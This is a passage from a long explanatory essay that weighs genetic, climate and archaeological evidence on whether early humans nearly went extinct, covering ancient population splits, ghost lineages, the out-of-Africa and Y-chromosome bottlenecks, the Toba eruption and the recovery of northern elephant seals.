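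Immediately after the split, A went through a sharp bottleneck, then grew until the two groups mixed. B had an effective size of about 39,200, much larger than A's. If its ratio of effective to census size was the typical 0.3 or so, B had about 130,000 people. Cousins and colleagues tested histories without a bottleneck in A, but none fitted the data comparably well.

They suggest that the bottleneck was a founder event, in which a small group moved away and became physically separated from the rest. The timing supports this, because such a group is small from the moment it splits off, whereas a disaster would have had to strike at about the time of the split by coincidence.

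The comparison between A and B is limited because cobraa cannot reliably estimate size changes in both groups, so the researchers assumed that B stayed the same size for the whole 1.2 million years. The figure of 39,200 is therefore a long-term average, and B could have been much smaller during A's bottleneck. It probably wasn't small for long, because that would have lowered the average. Still, the genetic evidence does not rule out a disaster that affected both groups.

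Neanderthal and Denisovan genomes, which the researchers did not use to fit the two-group history, give it some support. In modern African genomes, the DNA that cobraa traced to A differed from Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA by about 1.2 letters per 1,000, and the DNA it traced to B differed by about 2.8. At the study's mutation rate and generation length, these differences correspond to common ancestors about 1.4 million and 3.2 million years ago. Cousins and colleagues conclude that Neanderthals and Denisovans descended mainly from A, and that the two groups are not an artefact of the method.

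This check is useful but not conclusive. Cobraa tends to assign DNA to B when its lineages look very old. Some stretches of DNA look old only because they mutate faster than average, and those stretches would also differ more from Neanderthal DNA, whichever group they came from.

If the estimates are right, B was the larger population but contributed the smaller share of our ancestry, so ancestry shares are an unreliable guide to population size. DNA from B is scarcer near genes, as we would expect if some of it was harmful in combination with DNA from A, so natural selection may partly explain B's smaller share.

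The bottleneck in A is also more than half a million years older than the crash that Hu and colleagues inferred with FitCoal, so it gives that claim little support. Cousins and colleagues simulated DNA from their proposed population history and ran PSMC on it. The resulting curve was extremely similar to the one from real human genomes, which shows that their history can account for earlier results. The rises and falls that PSMC shows in our distant past may therefore partly reflect groups separating and mixing.

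### Were the groups really separate?

Other geneticists agree that our ancestors were divided into groups but disagree about how isolated the groups were. In *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa*, Ragsdale, Weaver and colleagues (2023) used 290 genomes from Africa and Eurasia, including newly sequenced genomes from 44 Nama people of southern Africa. They measured genetic diversity and how often variants at two places in the genome occur together, then looked for population histories that reproduce these measurements.

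A model that began with a single undivided population fitted the data poorly. The two best-fitting models begin with two populations, or "stems", that separated about 1.2 million years ago in one model and 1.7 million in the other. The stems continued to exchange migrants. In each generation, between 6 and 13 of every 100,000 gene copies came from the other stem, or about one migrant per generation for a population of 10,000. Leaving out this migration made the fit clearly worse. The migration kept the stems genetically similar, so only 1–4% of the genetic differentiation between today's populations goes back to them.

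In the better-fitting version, stem 1 went through a bottleneck that reduced its effective size to 100. This figure is very uncertain, because 100 was the lowest value the researchers allowed and the 95% confidence interval extends up to 851. The bottleneck came after the Neanderthal branch split off, which the researchers assume happened 550,000 years ago, so it is far too recent to be the one that cobraa dates to 1.5 million years ago.

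Even if stem 1 did become that small, its loss would have changed who is alive today but would not have ended humanity, because the same model has a second population, stem 2, from which much of our ancestry comes. Stem 2 supplied 70% of the ancestry of the Nama about 119,000 years ago. About 98,000 years ago it supplied half the ancestry of the other African populations, and therefore of the people who later left Africa.

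Cousins and colleagues think the two studies may disagree because their own model, cobraa, requires complete isolation followed by one mixing event, whereas Ragsdale and colleagues allow continuous migration. Cousins and colleagues accept that the truth is probably more complicated than their model. Both studies find a division more than a million years old, and I trust that finding more than the exact size of either bottleneck.

 

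In *Tracking human population structure through time from whole genome sequences*, Wang, Mathieson and colleagues (2020) estimated how much migration occurred between pairs of populations at different dates, and also found very old divisions. In pairs that included the San or the Mbuti of central Africa, at least about 1% of the ancestry came from lineages that had separated more than a million years ago, a pattern that a single clean split could not explain.

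### Ghost lineages

Geneticists call a population a ghost lineage if they know of it only from traces in the DNA of other populations. *Recovering signatures of archaic hominin introgression using ancestral recombination graphs* (Zhang, Biddanda and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACE, a method for finding such traces without ancient DNA. It reconstructs the family tree of each short stretch of the genome and looks for unusually long branches, which suggest that the stretch came from a population that had long been separate.

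Krywko's *Everyone alive may carry DNA from a ‘ghost lineage’ of human ancestors* reports that the researchers applied TRACE to 503 present-day genomes. TRACE recovered the known Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA and also found DNA from an unknown group in every population, making up about 0.5–1% of the genome. Live Science's *Scientists discover 2 new 'ghost' lineages that contributed DNA to modern humans* dates this group's split from our ancestors to about 800,000 years ago, while Krywko says only that it happened at least 500,000 years ago. The group must have mixed with our ancestors in Africa more than 50,000 years ago, since people everywhere carry its DNA. One candidate is *Homo heidelbergensis*, a human species that lived in Africa and Europe.

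The second ghost lineage is much older and left far less DNA. It separated from our ancestors about 1.8 million years ago, and its DNA makes up about 0.002% of the genomes of people from Oceania. Live Science reports that this DNA lies inside stretches of Denisovan DNA, so the Denisovans probably acquired it first and passed it on to modern humans.

Neither ghost lineage looks like cobraa's population B. The first contributed at most about 1% of our DNA, compared with 21% for B, and separated much later. The second is close to B in age, but its DNA has been found only in Oceanians, whereas everyone has ancestry from B. Zhang and colleagues also found ghost DNA in the region around *FOXP2*, a gene linked to speech, while Cousins and colleagues list the gene among those with the least ancestry from B, which suggests different sources.

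TRACE had a low false discovery rate in simulations, but Patrick Reilly, a computational biologist at Yale who was not involved in the study, told Krywko that any such method will produce some false positives. The April 2026 preprint *Genome-wide genealogies reveal deep admixtures forming modern humans* gives some support to the general picture. It describes GhostBuster, another method for detecting unsampled populations, and concludes that repeated mixing shaped modern humans.

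A population that supplied 1% of our DNA could have been as numerous as the one that supplied most of it, so these lineages add an unknown number of people to any estimate based on our main ancestors. They no longer exist as separate populations. We cannot tell from their DNA whether they died out after some of their members had mixed with our ancestors, or whether larger groups gradually absorbed them.

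### The exit from Africa

People whose ancestors come from outside Africa descend mainly from a small group that left the continent. This founder event is the best-established bottleneck in human history, though estimates of its date and severity vary.

*Indigenous Arabs are descendants of the earliest split from ancient Eurasian populations* applied PSMC to the genomes of people from the Arabian peninsula. Among those with Bedouin ancestry and those with Persian or South Asian ancestry, the effective population size was low between 100,000 and 30,000 years ago, and lowest about 60,000 years ago. A European genome showed the same pattern. The true bottleneck was probably shorter, because PSMC spreads sudden changes over long periods.

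*A Temporal Perspective on the Interplay of Demography and Selection* uses a population history that other researchers had inferred from 1,351 European Americans and 1,088 African Americans. In this history, the effective population size of the ancestors of non-Africans fell to 13% of its previous level 2,000 generations ago, or 50,000 to 58,000 years ago at 25 to 29 years per generation. About 920 generations ago, some 30,000 years after the first fall, the effective population size of the ancestors of Europeans fell again, to 55% of what was left, and then began to grow by 0.31% per generation.

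If the population before the exit had an effective size of 10,000 to 20,000, a fall to 13% would leave 1,300 to 2,600. The lower figure is close to the 1,280 that Hu and colleagues proposed for 930,000 years ago. The ancestors of most people alive today seem to have spent tens of thousands of years at about that effective size, while many other people lived in Africa.

Other estimates suggest a more severe bottleneck. Wang and colleagues simulated a thirtyfold reduction between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago and described it as similar in strength to the real bottleneck. Starting from their effective size of 20,000, this would remove about 40% of heterozygosity, compared with about 19% for a fall to 13% lasting 1,080 generations. The estimates therefore differ in the total amount of genetic drift, not just in whether the bottleneck was short and deep or long and mild.

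Most people probably lived in Africa at the time. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* compares how far effective size fell from its earlier peak in four groups:

| Group | Lowest effective size, as a share of the earlier peak |
|---|---|
| Khoisan | 74% |
| Yoruba | 31% |
| Europeans | 9% |
| Asians | 8% |

The Khoisan, a group of southern African peoples that includes the San, have had the largest effective size of the four since about 120,000 years ago. *African evolutionary history inferred from whole genome sequence data* studied 44 African populations and also found that the San had the largest effective sizes between about 200,000 and 60,000 years ago. Central African rainforest hunter-gatherers kept relatively large effective sizes too.

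Mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, gives a partly independent check. *Revisiting the African mtDNA landscape through complete mitochondrial genomes* reports that the female effective population size of Khoisan speakers rose slightly after 65,000 to 50,000 years ago. At about that time, the people who had left Africa were still few.

Founder events can produce very low estimates of population size without anyone dying. Suppose 1,000 people left an African population of 20,000. A geneticist who later studied only the migrants' descendants would infer a fall of 95%, even though the departure did not change the total number of people. The migrants may have been in great danger, but if all 1,000 had died, the other 19,000 would still have been alive in Africa, and others could have left later.

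Migration does not explain why effective size also fell among people who stayed in Africa, such as the ancestors of the Yoruba. Some researchers have blamed a volcanic eruption. Another possibility is that African populations became more separate from one another. When a population divides, two lineages within the same new group merge faster because the group is smaller. Each group then appears to have shrunk, even if the total has not changed. *African evolutionary history inferred from whole genome sequence data* finds that the effective sizes of African populations began to diverge about 200,000 years ago, which suggests that they were already separating by then.

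The dates are too uncertain to tie these declines to a single event. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* dates them to between 120,000 and 30,000 years ago, but it assumes a mutation rate twice the one Cousins and colleagues use. At the lower rate and the same generation length, they would date to between 240,000 and 60,000 years ago, in some cases long before the exit from Africa.

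### The fall in male lineages

Men inherit their Y chromosome from their father, so a man who has only daughters does not pass his on, however many grandchildren he has. Geneticists can therefore use the Y chromosome to estimate an effective population size for men, and mitochondrial DNA to estimate a separate one for women.

Karmin and colleagues did this in 2015. Zeng, Aw and Feldman (2018), in *Cultural hitchhiking and competition between patrilineal kin groups*, report that in those estimates the male effective size fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level between 7,000 and 5,000 years ago, in Africa, Europe and Asia, while the female effective size kept growing. At most, the two differed by a factor of 17.

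The fall happened at different times in different regions. Karmin and colleagues' dates range from 8,300 years ago in the Near East to 1,400 years ago in Siberia, according to *Patrilineal segmentary systems provide a peaceful explanation for the post-Neolithic Y-chromosome bottleneck* (Guyon, Guez and colleagues, 2024). A different group, using a higher mutation rate, dated the fall in Europe and the Near East to between 4,200 and 2,100 years ago.

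A disaster that killed most people would have reduced both male and female lineages. It also seems unlikely that only one man had children for every 17 women who did. Zeng and colleagues point out that this ratio is far outside the range anthropologists normally observe.

The paper also considers other explanations. Disease and stress can affect boys more than girls, but the effect is much too small to explain the bottleneck. Perhaps a few male farmers spread into new regions and had children with local women. But ancient DNA shows that early farming populations in western Eurasia were relatively large and diverse, and the bottleneck was deepest one or two thousand years after farming began. Growing inequality may have allowed some men to have many more children than others, but inequality kept increasing as chiefdoms and states appeared, and the bottleneck ended at about that time.

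Zeng and colleagues propose that competition between patrilineal kin groups, whose members trace their descent through their fathers, caused the fall in male lineages. The men in such a group have nearly identical Y chromosomes, so if a rival group kills them all, a whole male lineage disappears. Women usually marry into other groups, and the victors often take in the women of a defeated group, so female lineages survive.

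The researchers tested the idea in a simulation of 60 generations, or about 1,500 years. In each generation, fighting killed some men, with the highest losses in the smallest groups, and the survivors had enough sons to restore the original number of men. When Y chromosomes matched group membership, many male lineages died out early and one or a few came to dominate. Because the number of men recovered every generation, a lasting fall in population could not have caused the loss of lineages.

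Guyon and colleagues doubt that violence is needed to explain the fall in male lineages. Zeng and colleagues assume in their model that 15% of men die in fighting in each generation, and archaeologists disagree about how violent this period was. Guyon and colleagues propose instead that some kin groups grew faster than others, for example because they had higher status, and that large groups split along family lines, so close male relatives stayed together. When a small group died out by chance, a distinct set of Y chromosomes often disappeared with it.

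The simulation began with 1,500 people who mated at random for 20,000 generations and then formed five villages. In the patrilineal version, each village started with three kin groups, and a group could split once it passed a size limit of 100 to 200 people. Differences in growth between groups, combined with splits along family lines, greatly reduced the effective population size of males without any killing. The total population grew by 1% per generation over 100 generations, to 2.7 times its starting size.

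Male lineages have spread this way in real societies. Guyon and colleagues mention that about one in five men in north-west Ireland probably descends from the Uí Néill, a powerful medieval dynasty. But only about 14% of the patrilineal societies in one survey split their kin groups as the model requires, so it is uncertain whether the practice was once common enough to affect so much of the world. The simulation shows that the fall could have happened without violence, but it doesn't rule violence out. Zeng and colleagues' theory has the advantage of explaining the recovery, because chiefdoms and states suppressed fighting between kin groups.

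Neither explanation requires the human population to have shrunk. A man whose male line died out may have lived a long life and may have millions of descendants through his daughters.

The Y-chromosome bottleneck and the exit from Africa should not count as near-extinctions when estimating the natural extinction rate, and the bottleneck 1.5 million years ago probably shouldn't either, because DNA shows who left descendants rather than how many people were alive. Counting all three would seriously distort the estimate. It would imply one near-extinction every 500,000 years and, if a tenth of such events were fatal, an extinction rate of 1 in 5 million per year.

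## The Toba eruption 74,000 years ago

Toba is the only dated natural disaster that scientists have blamed for nearly wiping out our species. The volcano is on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, and its crater now holds a lake. *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption* (Park, Lane and colleagues, 2026) dates the eruption to about 73,700 years ago. It cites estimates that Toba threw out the equivalent of 2,800 to 5,300 cubic kilometres of solid rock, roughly a thousand times as much as Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991.

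### Ambrose's hypothesis

The anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed in 1998 that the eruption caused a crash in the human population. Ambrose's *Did the super-eruption of Toba cause a human population bottleneck?* (2003) defends the idea against critics. The hypothesis is a chain of claims:

1. The eruption put so much sulphur into the upper atmosphere that it caused a "volcanic winter" lasting about six years.
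2. This winter set off a thousand years of extreme cold, and a long glacial period followed, from 68,000 to 59,500 years ago.
3. The cold killed most of the people then alive. The survivors lived mainly in tropical refuges, the largest of them in equatorial Africa.
4. Human numbers stayed low for thousands of years and recovered when the climate improved. The hardship had favoured cooperation between distant groups, which later helped people to spread out of Africa.

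Genetic evidence for a bottleneck supports the hypothesis only if Toba caused the thousand years of cold as well as the six-year winter. Ambrose accepts that a bottleneck of a single generation has no significant effect on genetic diversity, so a six-year winter could have killed most people without leaving a detectable genetic trace. The bottleneck in the hypothesis lasts 11,500 years, or about 550 generations. At an effective size of 1,000, a population loses 0.05% of its heterozygosity in one generation and 24% in 550.

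### How sulphur cools the ground

Volcanic ash settles quickly, so the lasting cooling comes from sulphur dioxide, a gas that turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The droplets reflect sunlight, which cools the ground. They also absorb some of the heat the Earth gives off, which warms the ground, but after an eruption like Pinatubo, reflection is the stronger effect.

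McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues (2024) show in *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?* that the balance between reflecting sunlight and absorbing heat depends strongly on droplet size. Larger droplets reflect sunlight less effectively, but their ability to absorb heat changes less. At an average radius of about 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), the two effects cancel out. Big eruptions tend to produce big droplets because crowded droplets collide and merge, and more gas condenses onto each one. Ten times as much sulphur therefore produces much less than ten times as much cooling.

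Researchers often estimate the droplet size by scaling up from Pinatubo, which released about 18 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and produced droplets with a peak average radius of about 0.55 micrometres. For an eruption that releases M million tonnes, the estimated radius is 0.55 × (M/18)^k micrometres. If k is 0, all the extra sulphur forms new droplets of the same size. If k is 1/3, the number of droplets stays the same and their volume grows in proportion to the sulphur.

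For 2,000 million tonnes, a common assumption for Toba, the radius is 0.55 micrometres if k is 0, about 1.8 if k is 1/4 and about 2.6 if k is 1/3. McGraw and colleagues ran a climate model across the possible sizes, and the peak effect on global temperature ranged from about 11 °C of cooling to about 2 °C of warming.

### How cold did it get?

Rampino and Self, whose work in the early 1990s was Ambrose's source for the volcanic winter, estimated that the eruption cooled the globe by 3 to 5 °C for several years, and high latitudes by up to 15 °C. Later models by Timmreck and colleagues (2010) and Osipov and colleagues (2020) simulated how the droplets grew, but their results still differed widely. Black, Lamarque and colleagues, in *Global climate disruption and regional climate shelters after the Toba supereruption* (2021), ran 42 simulations with two amounts of sulphur and various seasons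 and starting climates.

| Estimate | Sulphur dioxide (million tonnes) | Peak global cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Osipov and colleagues | 2,000 | more than 8 °C |
| Timmreck and colleagues | 1,700 | 3.5 °C |
| Black and colleagues, high sulphur | 2,000 | 4.1 °C |
| Black and colleagues, low sulphur | 200 | 2.3 °C |
| McGraw and colleagues, best estimate | any amount | probably no more than 1.5 °C |
| Pinatubo, for comparison | 18 | 0.3–0.5 °C |

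The disagreement arises partly because nobody knows how much sulphur Toba released. Published estimates run from 70 to 6,600 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The volume of erupted rock is a poor guide to the amount, because Toba's magma was probably poorer in sulphur than Pinatubo's.

Ice cores contain sulphur from old eruptions, but matching a layer to Toba is difficult. Black and colleagues point out that an early match was somewhat circular, since researchers picked a very large sulphur peak in Greenland ice mainly because they expected Toba to have left one. More recent estimates for several candidate layers are about 150 to 350 million tonnes, close to the amounts in the low-sulphur simulations.

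The sulphur may have come from several eruptions. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity* (2023) describes at least 17 layers of ash in a sea-floor core taken near the volcano. It concludes that Toba's main phase probably consisted of six eruptions over about 10,000 years. If the sulphur was divided among them, each would have cooled the climate less than a single huge eruption.

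Droplet size matters even more than the amount of sulphur. McGraw and colleagues' model closely reproduced the cooling found in earlier studies when they used those studies' sulphur amounts and droplet sizes, but not when they used the sulphur amounts alone.

To narrow the range, McGraw and colleagues used the 1257 eruption of Samalas, an Indonesian volcano, which released about 120 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Tree rings suggest that summers over northern land were only about 1 °C cooler afterwards. The model reproduces this cooling only if the droplets were large, between about 0.86 and 1.22 micrometres. Extending the trend from Pinatubo and Samalas to larger eruptions gives the estimate of 1.5 °C of cooling or less. They consider cooling of more than 5 °C highly unlikely.

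This is a good reason to doubt the most severe estimates, but 1.5 °C is not a firm upper limit. The argument extrapolates from 120 million tonnes to 2,000 million, and the simulations don't account for large droplets sinking faster. No model that simulates droplet growth has produced an average radius of 2 micrometres, so warming of the whole planet is speculative.

### Cooling where people lived

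Most members of our species probably lived in Africa, where Black and colleagues found much milder effects than in the north. Even when the simulated eruption released 2,000 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa and India had less than a 5% chance of cooling by more than 4 °C in a year. Parts of Europe and Asia cooled by up to 10 °C. The southern oceans limited the cooling on nearby land, and in most simulations the droplets gathered mainly over the Northern Hemisphere.

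Reduced rainfall was a greater danger than frost in the warm regions. In the high-sulphur simulations, rainfall dropped sharply in parts of India and southern Africa. In the low-sulphur simulations, average global rainfall mostly stayed within its normal range.

McGraw and colleagues dispute that Africa and India were shelters. In most of their simulations, temperatures in northern India and at Lake Malawi in East Africa changed at least as much as the global average. They think conditions there could have been mild because they were mild everywhere. The two models disagree so much about regional patterns that we can't infer how cold Europe was from a mild climate at one African site, or the reverse.

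The Neanderthals in Europe and the Denisovans in Siberia were in the greatest danger from cold. The anthropologist John Hawks writes in *The so-called Toba bottleneck simply didn't happen* that Neanderthals did not seem to show an obvious decline at the time. But the archaeological record in both regions is thin, and Black and colleagues consider it insufficient to judge how the eruption affected either group.

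### Did Toba start a thousand cold years?

Ambrose's evidence for the long cold period comes mainly from Greenland ice. The ice core with the very large sulphur peak shows about six or seven years of heavy sulphur, then 200 years of unusually dusty air, and a cold spell of more than a thousand years. Ambrose also cites a core from the South China Sea that records an abrupt cooling of 1 °C just above the Toba ash.

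But the eruption may not have caused the cold spell that followed it. *The super-eruption of Toba, did it cause a human bottleneck?* (Gathorne-Hardy and Harcourt-Smith, 2003) notes that Greenland cooled by a similar amount before and after this episode. Ambrose replied that they had relied on smoothed data, and that the spell after Toba was the longest and most consistently cold in the 110,000-year record. Even if he is right, the length and consistency of the cold don't show that the volcano caused it.

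The timing is a bigger problem. Hawks quotes Yost and colleagues (2018), who report that rapid cooling in the Northern Hemisphere began a few hundred years before the eruption. They also mention a climate simulation by Robock and colleagues in which an eruption released 900 times as much sulphur dioxide as Pinatubo but did not start an ice age.

Evidence from another huge eruption points to a similar conclusion. In *Ice core evidence for the Los Chocoyos supereruption disputes millennial-scale climate impact*, Innes, Hutchison and colleagues (2025) argue that the Los Chocoyos eruption in Central America, about 84,000 years ago, did not have a thousand-year effect on climate.

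Toba may have deepened the cold for some years, but it probably didn't cause the thousand years of cold, so Ambrose's hypothesis doesn't explain how the eruption could have caused a bottleneck long enough to affect our genes.

### Mud from two African lakes

Toba's ash reached Africa as glass shards too small and sparse to see without a microscope. Their chemical composition shows that they came from Toba, so researchers can use them to identify layers of the same age in lake mud and archaeological sites thousands of kilometres apart.

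In 2013, Lane and colleagues found glass shards from Toba in sediment from Lake Malawi, but no sign of a volcanic winter. Yost and colleagues later examined charcoal and phytoliths (microscopic pieces of silica from plants) in the same lake's sediment and found very little change in the vegetation after the eruption. McGraw and colleagues use about 4 °C of cooling as the threshold for killing off organisms in the lake, and the lake's chemistry shows no sign of such a die-off.

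The Malawi record is good evidence against a severe winter in the region, but it could miss a shorter crisis. Park and colleagues describe its resolution as finer than a decade but too coarse to show year-to-year changes. For example, a sample containing eight years of mud could mix two dry years with six ordinary ones.

Park and colleagues therefore studied Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania, where the mud forms a pair of layers in most years. In the main dry season, cool air and wind mix the lake and bring up nutrients. These feed diatoms, algae whose glassy shells form a pale layer on the lake bed. A dark layer of mud and organic matter forms during the rest of the year. The researchers examined about 450 years of mud, including a layer of Toba glass 0.3 millimetres thick.

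For about 260 years before the eruption, the pale layers were faint or missing, which suggests a warm, wet climate. The first dry season after the ash fell left a pale layer 1.2 millimetres thick, so the lake must have mixed unusually deeply or for unusually long. The next dark layer was thin, a sign of poor rains. By the third year, the lake was mixing less again. Park and colleagues conclude that the drought lasted less than two years, and that the eruption's direct effects probably ended within about 18 months.

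They also estimate how much Toba cooled the region. A fall of more than about 2 °C would have mixed the whole lake and replaced the fine annual layers with thick bands. This mixing did not happen even during the cooler decades later in the record. The chemical changes after Toba were about a quarter of the full range over the 450 years. If these changes were roughly proportional to the cooling, the region cooled by no more than 1 °C, and more likely by 0.5 °C or less.

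The temperature estimate depends on that assumption, but the estimate of how long the crisis lasted comes almost directly from the layers. A six-year winter would be easy to see in mud that records individual seasons. The 1.2-millimetre pale layer was no thicker than many that formed in later decades, so people in the area would have faced similar dry seasons without an eruption.

The mud in Lake Chala records the climate of one part of East Africa, but Park and colleagues extend the result to the wider Horn of Africa, which also gets its rain from the Indian Ocean. They conclude that the eruption is unlikely to have significantly affected human populations in Africa. They infer this from the climate, since the mud contains no record of hunger.

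### People before and after the ash

Archaeologists have found traces of people in Africa and India from around the time of the eruption. In southern Africa, Smith and colleagues (2018) identified volcanic glass from Toba at two sites, one at Pinnacle Point on the South African coast. They compared the level of the glass with the remains of human activity and concluded that people thrived through the eruption and the colder period that followed. The coast was rich in food, so it may have been one of the easier places to survive.

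Conditions were harsher at Shinfa-Metema, in the lowlands of north-western Ethiopia. Kappelman and colleagues (2024) found Toba glass there among stone tools and animal bones. The remains suggest that people caught more fish as a seasonal river shrank into shallow pools during long dry seasons. They adapted their diet to drought and stayed, which is evidence against a population crash at that site.

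India is much closer to the volcano, and some of its valleys received thick deposits of ash. Petraglia and colleagues (2007) found similar stone tools below and above the ash at Jwalapuram in southern India. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reports that people also lived in the north before and after the eruption. However, archaeologists disagree about when our species reached India. The toolmakers may have belonged to another human group, in which case these sites show that humans survived near the volcano, but not necessarily that our ancestors or close relatives did.

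According to the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *New Study Challenges ‘Volcanic Winter’ Theory After Ancient Toba Eruption* (2025), a study led by Gopesh Jha found signs of several years of hotter, drier conditions in the weathering of the ash at Jwalapuram. The researchers suggest that the eruption disrupted the monsoon. They think this would have been hard on people but consider near-extinction unlikely, at least in South Asia.

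The evidence from these sites can't rule out a severe crisis lasting a few years. Layers of tools and bones usually build up over decades or centuries, so people could have abandoned a site for 20 years and returned without leaving a visible gap. If nine out of ten people died and the survivors then increased by 1% a year, the population would recover in about 230 years. Such a crash would be just as hard to detect in genes. If the effective size fell from 10,000 to 1,000 and recovered at the same rate, the population would lose only about 0.2% of its heterozygosity.

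The sites are better evidence against a long collapse. If only a few small groups had survived in equatorial Africa and stayed small for thousands of years, people would probably not have remained in both Ethiopia and the far south of the continent. Ambrose argued in 2003 that African sites from this period are remarkably scarce, as we would expect after a crash. Discoveries since then have weakened that argument, and a scarcity of sites, like the fossil gap around 900,000 years ago, was never strong evidence of a crash on its own.

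### A bottleneck at the wrong time

Ambrose pointed to many genetic studies that found a bottleneck in the Late Pleistocene, the period from about 129,000 to 11,700 years ago. Gathorne-Hardy and Harcourt-Smith objected that the studies described a long period of small population size followed by growth at some time between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. A sudden volcanic crash should have left signs of a large population both before and after it. Ambrose replied that the hypothesis had always included a long bottleneck. The hypothesis then fits the genetic pattern, but only by relying on the thousand years of cold and the glacial period.

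The range of possible dates is also so wide that a match with Toba means little. Hawks adds that the date when a population began to grow does not reliably show when it shrank, because a group could have been small for 50,000 years before conditions allowed it to expand.

Researchers using whole genomes have since dated the bottleneck further from the Toba eruption. Yost and colleagues write that the estimates are converging on about 50,000 years ago and that geneticists now attribute the bottleneck to the small group that left Africa. An earlier decline, between about 150,000 and 130,000 years ago, doesn't match the eruption's date either, and may reflect a smaller population or groups becoming separate.

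The figure of 10,000 humans seems to be an estimate of the long-term effective size of the human population, though people often repeat it as the number who survived Toba.

### Apes and other animals

A disaster that almost wiped out humans across Africa should have hit other animals too. Great apes are a useful comparison because they depend on tropical forests and cannot store food, make clothes or trade with distant groups. A sharp bottleneck in several ape species about 74,000 years ago would be good evidence for Ambrose's hypothesis.

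In 2003, Ambrose could offer only one possible example, the eastern chimpanzee, which appears to have begun expanding from a mountain refuge about 67,000 years ago. This evidence is weak because it covers one subspecies and dates its growth rather than its decline. Ambrose argued that too few species had suitable genetic data for a proper test. A brief crash would also be as hard to detect in apes as in humans, so finding no bottleneck in apes would be evidence mainly against a long one.

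Gathorne-Hardy and Harcourt-Smith found no mammal extinctions linked to Toba. They point in particular to the Mentawai Islands, about 350 kilometres from the volcano. Nine species of rainforest mammals, including four primates, live only there, and their ancestors have been isolated for about 3 million years. They would probably have died out if ash had fallen heavily or the forest had failed for long. Ambrose replied that the ash spared the islands because they were upwind. But being upwind would not have protected them from a worldwide winter.

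Ambrose also argued that no one should expect mass extinctions from Toba, since a comparable eruption more than 400 million years ago apparently caused none. This is a fair answer to the claim that Toba must have wiped out other species if it reduced human numbers, but a weaker defence of the idea that humans nearly died out. Humans lived in many habitats and ate many kinds of food, so a disaster that left very few of them alive would probably have driven some more specialised animals extinct.

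### Did it reduce human numbers, or nearly end the species?

Toba very probably killed people. Anyone living close to the volcano would have died, and thick ash could have ruined food supplies in parts of India. If the higher estimates of sulphur are right, several very cold years could also have killed many Neanderthals and Denisovans. It is harder to say whether the total human population fell by much. The record from Lake Chala makes a large fall in East Africa unlikely, but no record elsewhere is detailed enough to rule out a few years of high mortality followed by a quick recovery.

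The evidence against near-extinction is much stronger. Near-extinction would require disaster in almost every inhabited region at once, and the best climate record from Africa shows less than two years of drought and slight cooling. Even if 50,000 people had been alive and 90% had died, 5,000 would have remained, probably in several separate regions. Nobody would be here to study Toba if it had killed everyone, which affects how far we can generalise from this eruption but not how close it came to ending the species.

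## Small populations whose fate is known: elephant seals, mammoths and Neanderthals

A population of 5,000 people is small but not necessarily about to die out. Our own ancestry is a poor guide to the danger because our ancestors survived every bottleneck they experienced, so other populations are more informative. Hunters reduced the northern elephant seal to a few dozen animals, and it recovered. A few hundred woolly mammoths lasted 6,000 years on an Arctic island before dying out. The Neanderthals, who were human and numbered in the thousands or tens of thousands, died out about 40,000 years ago.

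### How small numbers kill

Births and deaths depend partly on luck, which averages out only in large groups. In a simple model that ignores sex and age, each member of a population gives birth once every 25 years on average and dies at the same rate. A population of 50 then has a 29% chance of dying out within 1,000 years through bad luck alone. For a population of 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 50 billion. Very small groups also risk being left with only one sex. If only eight young are born, there is a 1 in 128 chance that all of them are the same sex.

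Droughts and epidemics are different because they raise everyone's chance of dying at the same time. These risks do not average out in a large population, although it still has more survivors after a bad year.

Low density can also reduce the birth rate, which biologists call an Allee effect. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) mention the difficulty of finding a mate and the further problems of cooperative species. A small band may have too few adults to hunt large animals, defend a carcass from scavengers or help look after children. Fewer births shrink the population further, which lowers the birth rate again.

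Nearly everyone carries some damaging mutations whose effects stay hidden as long as the other copy of the gene works. Inbreeding is harmful because a child of two relatives may inherit the same damaged copy from both. Hoffman, Vendrami and colleagues (2024) explain in *Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event* that populations that have been small for a long time usually carry fewer of these hidden mutations. Inbreeding exposes the worst ones, and natural selection then removes them, a process called purging. Mildly harmful mutations are harder to remove and can spread to the whole population by chance. A large population that suddenly collapses has had no time for purging, so a crash to 100 is more dangerous than one would expect from populations that have long been small.

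Finally, a small population often lives in one place, where a single disaster can reach all of it. If a region has a 1% chance each century of a disaster that kills everyone there, a species that lives only in that region has at least a 1% chance of dying out each century. If the species lives in three such regions and their disasters are independent, the chance that all three are struck in the same century is one in a million. Living in several regions gives much less protection against a worldwide disaster.

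### Northern elephant seals

Northern elephant seals were abundant along the Pacific coast of North America in the eighteenth century. Commercial sealers killed nearly all of them between 1810 and 1860, and by the 1890s people thought the species was extinct. A few had survived on Guadalupe Island, off Mexico. There were about 350 seals by 1922, when the species gained legal protection, and about 225,000 by 2010.

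Hoffman and colleagues sequenced parts of the genomes of 96 seals and used the site frequency spectrum to compare three histories: a bottleneck of six generations, a bottleneck of ten generations and no recent bottleneck. The six-generation bottleneck fitted best, with an effective size of 6 (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 7.5). Before the hunting, the effective size was about 12,900, though this figure is much less certain. Complete genomes from 20 seals gave similar results.

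A few male elephant seals father most of the pups, so the effective population size is unusually low for the number of animals. If there were ten seals for each unit of effective size, about 60 were alive, which agrees with an older estimate of 20 to 100 in 1890.

The seals have very little genetic variation today. The two copies of a northern elephant seal's genome differ at about 1.8 letters in every 10,000, compared with 14.9 in the southern elephant seal, a closely related species that did not go through a severe bottleneck. But six generations at an effective size of 6 should remove only about 41% of the differences between the two copies, so northern seals probably had less variation than southern seals even before the hunting. The best-fitting history also includes an effective size of only about 270 during the last ice age.

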